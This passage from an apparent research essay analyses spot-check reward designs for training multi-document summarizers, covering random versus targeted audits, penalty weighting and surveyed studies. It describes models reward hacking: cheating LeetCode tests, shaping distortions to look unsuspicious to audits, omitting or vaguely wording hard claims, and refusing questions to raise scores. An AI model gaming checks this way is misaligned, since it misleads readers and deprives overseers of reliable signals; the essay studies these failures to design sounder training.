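The programming experiments, by contrast, seem to favor targeted checks. On LeetCode, randomly auditing a third of the passing programs barely slowed cheating, while auditing the groups with the fewest passes nearly eliminated it. Much of this difference comes from the size of the penalty. With a third of passes audited at random, a cheating program earned about 1.5 points on average (3.5 if undetected, −2.5 if exposed), three times as much as an honest failure. At this penalty, random audits would have had to cover more than half the passes to make cheating earn less than an honest failure.

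In the chat experiments, the penalty rose as audits became rarer, which kept the expected penalty constant. When Li and colleagues scaled the penalty in a similar way on Countdown-Code and didn't divide by the standard deviation, random audits did suppress cheating, but accuracy fell. Random audits can therefore work on programming problems if the penalty is large enough and isn't rescaled before the update.

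The two targeted rules also used different selection criteria. The chat rule was based on a single response, whose wording the policy controls directly. Li and colleagues selected groups by how many of their 16 responses passed, and an undetected cheat has the largest advantage in groups where few other responses pass. This probably mattered more than the hit rate, which was only about 1.3 times that of random group audits.

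Even this rule can lose its advantage as the policy changes. In the runs where an exposed cheat received the same reward as an ordinary failure, cheating spread until most groups had many passes. The share of cheats in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%, and the groups with the fewest passes then contained no more cheats than randomly chosen groups. When an exposed cheat received −2.5 instead, cheating collapsed before it could spread this far.

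Random audits on LeetCode were also weakened by the division by the group's standard deviation, which the chat runs left out.

The fault was also more common at the start of the LeetCode runs. About 24% of responses were already cheats, so auditing had to reverse a habit that training was rewarding. The chat runs started from a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning, and only one in ten of its responses exceeded the tolerance. No experiment has varied these four differences one at a time. A summarizer that distorts a claim or two in most of its summaries would probably be closer to the LeetCode case.

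### Selection rules designed around honesty

Checks that depend on what someone reports don't have to encourage misreporting. In *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019) study students who grade one another's work as good or bad. A student earns a reward only if a teaching assistant checks the grade and agrees with it. Reading the work takes effort, and the system's designer wants every student to gain most by reading it and reporting honestly, whatever the others do.

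In one example, 80% of the work is good, graders judge correctly 90% of the time, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort. With three students per assignment and a fixed check probability, the assistant must grade half of all assignments. If the probability depends on the grade each student gives, 18% is enough. The check probability is then about 10% for a grade of "good" and 29% for "bad". A lazy student who always guesses "good" will usually agree with the assistant, so checking "good" grades less often reduces the reward that student can expect.

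The saving shrinks as more students grade each assignment, and the designer must know how accurate the graders are and how common good work is. Students also want to be checked because they earn nothing otherwise, whereas a summarizer can only lose points from a spot-check. Zarkoob and colleagues nevertheless show that a selection rule can safely use the report if the designer works out in advance how people could exploit it.

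### A random floor with extra checks

A summarizer's trainer can combine both approaches by giving every claim a small chance of being checked and raising that chance for suspicious claims. The trainer then divides each penalty by the probability that the claim would be checked.

Suppose a program marks 8 of 40 claims as suspicious, and the budget is still an average of two checks per summary. The trainer uses half the budget to give every claim a floor of 0.025 on its check probability, and the other half to raise that probability by 0.125, to 0.15, for the suspicious claims. With a full-check penalty of 1 point, a flag subtracts 6.7 points for a suspicious claim and 40 for any other. The table covers a summary with two distortions, assuming that draws are independent and the checker makes no mistakes.

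| Design | Suspicious distortions | Distortions found per summary | Average deduction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Any number | 0.10 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Mixed | Both | 0.30 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Mixed | One | 0.18 | 2 | 6.7 |
| Mixed | Neither | 0.05 | 2 | 8.8 |

The mixed design finds more distortions than uniform checks if the program marks more than 20% of them as suspicious. But it makes the reward less noisy only if the program marks more than 60%, because the rare flags on other claims count heavily. So a selection rule can find more distortions per check and still give the policy a worse training signal. Raising the floor to 0.04 lowers the 60% threshold to 36%, so a trainer with a mediocre program should spend most of the budget on the floor. Li and colleagues used a floor of 0.1 in their unequal group audits, so no correction had a weight above ten. Those audits recovered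 most of the accuracy lost with uniform ones.

With these weights, the average penalty for a distortion is 1 point whether or not it looks suspicious. This is no longer true if the trainer caps large penalties. With a cap of 10 points, the average penalty is still 1 point for a suspicious distortion but only 0.025 × 10 = 0.25 for an unsuspicious one. If each distortion earns half a point, the policy can increase its reward by making its distortions look unsuspicious. To prevent this, the floor on the checking probability must be at least the full-check penalty divided by the cap, which is 0.1 here. For 40 claims, that floor alone requires four checks per summary, twice the original budget.

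The floor also provides a measurement that targeted checks can't. Tax authorities face the same choice. They want to audit the returns most likely to recover money, but they also need an unbiased estimate of underreporting across all taxpayers. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) describes a way to do both in American tax audits, in which the authority decides how much precision in the estimate to give up for extra revenue. The paper leaves open how the choice of audits would affect tax evasion.

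A trainer can watch for the equivalent effect in a summarizer. Over 1,000 summaries, the floor in the example yields about 800 checks of unsuspicious claims. A perfect checker would find about 16 distortions if 2% of those claims were distorted, and about 40 if 5% were. A rise from 16 to 40 would suggest that distortions are moving to claims the program overlooks, and that the trainer should update the program or raise the floor.

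## What claim-check rewards do to summaries in practice

Random and targeted checks both draw from the claims that a summary makes, so neither can find what the summary leaves out.

### A misleading summary that passes every check

Suppose a user asks whether a drug relieves back pain and supplies 20 trials. Patients improved in twelve of them, the drug did no better than a placebo in six, and patients got worse in two. The summarizer writes 40 claims:

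- 36 accurate claims describe the twelve successful trials.
- Three accurate claims in the last paragraph cover the six trials that found no benefit.
- One claim in the opening sentence reads "nearly all trials found that the drug helped" and cites four of the successful trials.

The summary omits the two trials in which patients got worse. A checker who compares each claim with its cited sources would pass all 40 claims, so even a full check wouldn't lower the reward. Yet a reader would conclude that the drug almost always works and does no harm.

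The checker can notice the missing trials only by starting from the list of sources instead of the summary. Noticing that six trials got three claims while twelve got 36 requires comparing each group's share of the summary with its share of the evidence.

### Why short, vague summaries score well

Checks on stated claims also affect how much a summary says. Even a careful summarizer makes mistakes, and every extra claim is another chance to make one. Suppose 30 of the 40 claims are easy, each with a 1% chance of a mistake, and the other ten are hard, each with a 10% chance. The table compares the average reward for the whole summary with the average reward for a version that keeps only ten easy claims. It assumes mistakes are independent and the checker catches all of them.

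| Reward | All 40 claims | Ten easy claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point if every claim is correct | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Share of claims that are correct | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 1 point off for each distortion | −1.3 | −0.1 |

The short version scores higher under all three rewards. For the last two, a spot-check with correct weights gives the same average scores as checking every claim, so it still favors shorter summaries.

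When each distortion loses a point, the model benefits from keeping a hard claim only if the claim adds more than 0.1 points to the cheap reward. Wording a claim vaguely lowers the risk of a penalty, as leaving it out does. "Several trials reported benefits" is hard to get wrong, while "pain fell by 1.3 points on a ten-point scale after twelve weeks" contains three numbers that could each be wrong. False flags add to this pressure, as described earlier.

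### Drawing passages from the sources

A trainer can find omissions by picking a random source passage and checking whether the summary represents it. The request determines the set of passages, so the summarizer can't avoid this check by leaving something out. Inverse-probability weighting works for passages as it does for claims.

Most passages don't belong in a summary, though. If the 20 trials contain 1,000 passages and each trial states its main result in two of them, only four passages would reveal the two missing trials, so a random draw would find an omission 0.4% of the time. If the checker instead draws a whole trial and asks whether the summary reports its main result, one draw in ten finds a missing trial, and the checker may only have to read an abstract. This check won't catch omitted findings from deeper in a source, such as a side effect listed in an appendix.

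The checker must also decide what counts as representing a source. "Results varied" arguably covers all 20 trials. A stricter test is to ask someone who has read only the summary whether patients got worse in any trial. Emphasis is harder to judge. Two careful readers may disagree about how much space the six trials without a benefit deserve, so checkers would probably agree less often about emphasis than about stated claims.

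Rewarding coverage can also make summaries too long, since a longer summary covers more. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* rewarded summaries for covering more of each source's topics and for keeping their own topics close to those of the sources. In early trials, some summaries were still five times the target length. The researchers added a length reward that is 1 at the target, 0.61 at half the target and 0.37 at twice the target. A trainer who combines claim checks with source checks would probably need a similar limit, because claim checks reward saying less while source checks reward saying more.

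### Checking a count across sources

A checker has to read all 20 studies to confirm a statement such as "nearly all trials found that the drug helped" or "12 of 20 studies agree." Reading only some of them is unreliable. Suppose a summary says that 12 studies agree, but only 8 do. If the checker reads 5 at random and flags the statement when fewer than 3 of them agree, the checker will flag this false count 70% of the time, but would also flag a true count of 12 about 30% of the time.

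The summarizer can make this check much easier by listing the twelve studies it counted, so that each entry is a claim about a single study. If only eight studies agree, at least four entries are wrong, and reading five of the 20 studies at random has at least a 72% chance of exposing one. A checker who makes no mistakes never flags a correct list. Drawing only from the twelve listed studies raises the chance to at least 93%, but it misses any study that the summarizer wrongly left off the list.

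Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, built a multi-document summarizer that keeps such lists. The system breaks each source into claims, stores the exact quotation behind each one, and groups claims from different sources that state the same thing. It then writes sentences from selected groups and labels each sentence so it can be traced to the quotations. Guan reports that, for statements drawn from several sources, this raised the recall of supporting passages from 38% to 64% without increasing the number of cited sources. People also verified each claim 3.4 times as fast. On news stories with conflicting sources, the summaries reported disagreements that other systems had silently resolved.

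A stored quotation doesn't guarantee that a sentence is faithful, because the system may misread the quotation or group two claims that differ slightly. The system uses a second model to confirm that grouped claims imply each other. Without this step, the precision of the grouping fell from 90% to 71%. Guan did not train the writing model by reinforcement learning, but a trainer could use the groups left out of a summary as a list of possible omissions to spot-check.

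### What models lose when every claim must be supported

Training on claim checks has made models more accurate but less detailed. Roit and colleagues found signs of this in 2023 with one-sentence summaries of single news articles. Three people rated each of 100 summaries. In the run with the weaker limit on drift, raters judged the summary fully supported 57% of the time, up from 27%, while the average length fell from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens.

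In a run with a stronger limit, the researchers examined 60 summaries whose classifier verdict had changed during training, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as the suspected offence behind an arrest. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, ended up writing summaries half as long as the human-written references.

The new summaries were shorter, but raters were more likely to find the important information in them than in the old ones (78% of ratings compared with 62%), perhaps because they contained fewer invented details. However, the classifier accepted 95% of summaries, far more than the human raters did. In 28 of the 39 summaries that most raters found unsupported, the fault was an added detail that wasn't in the article, such as a name, number, place or job title, and the classifier had accepted most of them.

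*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss of detail more directly. The training data included questions about 2,000 long web documents, and some of the questions asked for a full or partial summary. A judge model split each answer into claims and compared them with the document. The answer earned 1 point if the document supported every claim and 0 otherwise. It lost up to 0.2 points for faulty formatting and up to 0.2 for giving little detail.

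The table shows results on FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of answers based on a supplied document. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Model | All claims supported (% of answers) | Supported claims (%) | Claims per answer | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B before training | 35.0 | 85.2 | 14.2 | 12.1 |
| MiMo-7B after training | 82.3 | 95.4 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 47.1 | 83.6 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
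| Qwen3-4B after training | 82.4 | 92.6 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The average answer lost about three supported claims for every unsupported one. Some of the supported claims may have been filler, but readers of a research summary would probably want many of them.

The penalty for giving little detail was too small to prevent this. A detailed answer could receive at most 0.2 points more than a sparse one, so adding detail raised the expected reward only if it lowered the chance of a perfect score by less than 20 percentage points. In the earlier example, going from 10 claims to 40 lowers that chance by 64 percentage points. Wang and colleagues tried three ways to stop answers from getting shorter and report that each had drawbacks.

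The models also learned caution faster than accuracy. On short trivia questions, MiMo-7B's rate of wrong answers fell sharply in the first 40 training steps, while its share of correct answers hardly changed. It answered more questions correctly only later. A human review found that the trained models declined to answer 20% to 30% of the questions on a benchmark of biographies without source documents. The evaluation counts an answer without claims as fully correct, so refusals raise the score.

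The same judge model graded the answers both in training and on FACTS Grounding, so some of the improvement may come from wording that this judge tends to accept. Human readers comparing the answers could find a smaller improvement.

### Adding a reward for detail

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a model to answer open-ended factual questions without source documents. A program extracted the claims from each answer and checked them against web search results. When the reward depended only on the share of supported claims, the answers became much shorter. When it also depended on the number of supported claims, the model added correct facts that did not answer the question. For example, when asked who Leon Wildes was, it said that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law.

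The final reward therefore had three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W$$

Here T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that the search results support. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer over a reference model's, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and overall quality.

λ determines how likely an extra claim must be to pass the check before adding it raises the average reward. Suppose an answer has ten claims, all supported, and adding an eleventh leaves W unchanged. If λ is 0, the eleventh claim raises the average reward only if it is more than 91% likely to be supported. The threshold falls to 82% when λ is 0.1 and to 44% when λ is 1. With a λ of 1, adding some claims that are more likely to fail the check than to pass it would therefore raise the average reward.

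On six benchmarks, training cut the share of unsupported claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points and increased the number of supported facts in answers by 23%, so training on claim checks does not always shorten answers. A judge model rated the trained model's answers better than the original model's more than half the time. The evaluation used a slower version of the program that graded the training answers, so it probably shares some of that program's blind spots.

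The number of supported claims in a summary is a poor measure of its coverage. In the drug example, 36 accurate claims about the successful trials would earn a large reward for detail, and two claims about the harmful trials would add almost nothing to it. The reward must instead depend on whether the summary reports particular findings, which requires a list of those findings.

### Rewards based on a fixed list

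Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) used such a list in *Chaining the Evidence* to train search agents, models that look for answers on the web. Each question describes its answer through a chain of clues about people, places or works that the agent must identify. Before training, a model split each question into single statements with blanks for the unknown names. The agent satisfied a statement if its response filled in the names, the pages it cited supported the completed statement, and a chain of other supported statements connected that statement to the final answer.

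These *Citation-aware Rubric Rewards* count only if the final answer is correct:

$$R = 0.7\,O + 0.3\,O\,\frac{r}{r_{\max}}$$

O is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r is the share of statements that the response satisfied, and r_max is the highest share in the group. Since the list is fixed, omitting a statement lowers r as much as failing to support it. With the rewards in the previous examples, the model could raise its share of supported claims by making fewer claims.

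The researchers trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 2,234 questions, and a judge model graded both the answers and the citations. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard search questions, the larger model started at 20.5% when it could use a long context. Rewarding only correct answers lowered this to 18.9%, while adding the citation reward raised it to 24.8%. The smaller model scored 17.5% with the citation reward and 14.7% without it. These scores cover short answers with known solutions, so they don't measure how faithful the accompanying explanations were.

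The method counts the citation reward only when a response's answer is correct, but a summary has no single correct answer. It also divides each response's share of satisfied statements by the highest share in its group, so a correct response with the highest share gets full marks even if it satisfied only one statement in five.

*DeepRubric* (2026) is closer to multi-source summarization. Zhu, Wei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for documents and write long reports about them. To build the training data, they had a language model start from a broad topic, retrieve documents from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers, and repeatedly split the topic into narrower questions that the documents could answer. The model then combined about five of these questions into one research request with about seven grading criteria. About 58% of the criteria ask for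 a particular fact from the documents, and the rest ask for comparison or reasoning. A stronger model revised most of the requests and criteria, without annotation by human experts.

Half the reward measured how well a report met these criteria. Format counted for 20%, citations for 20%, and the use of search tools for 10%. For the citation reward, a judge model checked whether the cited passages were relevant and supported each claim. A factual claim without a citation counted as unsupported. Comparing claims with their citations made up 60% of the citation reward, or 12% of the total. The rest covered things like the number and placement of citations.

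Zhu and colleagues first trained the model on 200 example reports, then used reinforcement learning to train it on 8,864 requests. The table shows the effect of the second stage on a benchmark of questions about scientific literature.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | 78.4 | 86.4 |
| Citation precision | 83.9 | 91.5 |
| Citation recall | 61.4 | 72.2 |
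| Overall score | 79.5 | 86.0 |

Coverage and citation quality rose together, unlike in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. The criteria probably helped, because a report lost points if it left out a required fact. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the citation reward, since the model trained on all four parts at once.

Under these weights, a single distortion can have little effect on the reward. In a report with 40 claims, one completely unsupported claim lowers the total by 0.12/40, or 0.003 points. Failing one of seven equally weighted criteria lowers it by 0.5/7, or 0.071 points, about 24 times as much. A distortion that helps the report meet a criterion could therefore raise the total reward even if the citation judge catches it every time. However, the criteria judge also sees the supporting evidence for factual criteria, so it might not credit the distorted claim.

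Zhu and colleagues tested how well criteria drawn from documents expose errors. They took reports on 750 requests and replaced three to five facts in each, such as names, dates or negations, with plausible errors. With criteria drawn from the documents, the judge scored the original above the altered version in 93.9% of pairs. The figure was 86.8% with criteria that a model had written from the request and its own search results. So criteria drawn from the sources can expose distortions as well as omissions. A single missing "may" would be much harder to detect, especially if none of the seven criteria concerned that claim.

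After 75 training steps, the model trained on criteria drawn from the documents averaged 67.1 across three benchmarks, compared with 63.3 for the one trained on the search-based criteria. But the document-based criteria covered only about five of the roughly 39 narrow questions that a typical set of documents produced, so a report could omit anything else without losing points for coverage. Preventing this requires either a long list of criteria or a new random selection each time.

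### Thomson and the claims that contradict their sources

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe language models from the company Thomson Reuters for legal, tax and journalistic work. As part of their training, the models write research reports that cite legal sources, and a judge model compares every claim with the documents cited in its paragraph. A claim without adequate support can still pass if it follows from other claims that the judge has verified. The factuality reward is the average of these scores over all claims:

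| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| The documents support the claim | 1 |
| They support part of it | 0.5 |
| The claim has no citation or no support | 0.1 |
| The cited documents are irrelevant | 0.05 |
| The documents contradict the claim | 0 |

Over the first stage of reinforcement learning, the smaller model's share of directly supported claims rose from 47% to 65%. Uncited claims fell from 13% to about 1%, and claims with irrelevant citations fell from 19% to 14%. The share of claims that contradicted their sources rose to 9.0% partway through training and then fell back, ending only 0.2 percentage points lower than it began.

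The scores help explain why contradictions persisted. Replacing a contradicted claim with an uncited one raises the score by only 0.1, while adding a good citation to an uncited claim raises it by 0.9. The model therefore mainly learned to cite more and better. Chen, Parker and colleagues are reassured that contradictions did not increase. They have some reason to be, since the judge could compare more claims with a source as training went on, and so could have found more contradictions. But contradictions are the clearest distortions, and training barely reduced them. A spot-check reward that scores "unsupported" and "contradicted" claims almost the same could have this weakness too.

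Other rewards were meant to prevent omissions and padding. Legal and other experts listed the points a good report should cover, and a judge model checked each report against the lists. The trainers also rewarded relevance and the use of distinct sources. In a separate task based on supplied documents, responses earned a bonus for the number of supported claims, so that they could not score well by making only one or two easy claims. Each additional supported claim added less to the bonus.

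During the first stage of training, the score for clear writing rose steadily, from about 0.91 to 0.95 for the smaller model, while the score for completeness stayed comparatively flat until late in training. In a later stage, the model searched for documents and wrote whole reports by itself, and its reward depended on the finished report. Factuality and completeness improved the most from before to after training in this setting. Covering the required points may depend on finding the right documents, which training on separate steps may not teach well.

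The shares in this section come from the judge model. The researchers used experts to calibrate the rewards and also ran a preference study with practising lawyers. But preferring a report is different from comparing it with its sources, as the earlier results on human raters showed.

### What full checks can't show about spot-checks

A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no training run that rewarded a multi-source summarizer by checking a random sample of its claims. One may exist elsewhere, but the closest evidence so far comes from the systems described above, whose judges graded every claim or criterion.

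Results from training on full checks are a reasonable guide to the incentives in spot-check training that don't depend on sampling. With correct weights, a spot-check gives the same average reward as a full check, so a summarizer trained on spot-checks would also gain by leaving out difficult claims. Adding source checks should counteract this in both cases. The results are a better guide for Thomson's average over claims than for the rule used by Wang and colleagues, because checking two randomly drawn claims can't give an unbiased estimate of whether all 40 are correct.

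Scoring the same report several times shows much more about a reward's noise than a single full check does. Before training, Chen, Parker and colleagues score each report repeatedly, then divide the variation between different reports by the variation between repeated scores for the same report. A ratio near 1 means signal and noise are about equal. They reject rewards in which noise dominates, and they found that the ratio helped predict whether training would improve a reward.

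Spot-checks do poorly on the same test. Suppose the summaries in a group contain two distortions on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the trainer checks two of 40 claims, the reward for the same summary varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of about 6.0. The ratio of the first standard deviation to the second is then about 0.17, even with a perfect checker. Checking 20 claims raises it to 0.72. The ratio describes a single summary, so averaging over many groups can still reveal the signal.

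These systems also provide no evidence about a summarizer that learns which claims are likely to be checked, because every claim was equally certain to be checked. They can show how a model adapts to a judge's blind spots, but human checkers may have different ones. DeepRubric's training produced 71,680 reports, far too many for people to verify in full.

Researchers could fill part of this gap with the existing systems. A judge model already grades every claim, so they could train one model on all the verdicts and another on a random 5%, with each sampled verdict weighted by 20. The verdicts withheld from the second model would show where its distortions occur. Human readers could also compare a sample of both models' summaries with the sources, working from source to summary as well as from claim to source.
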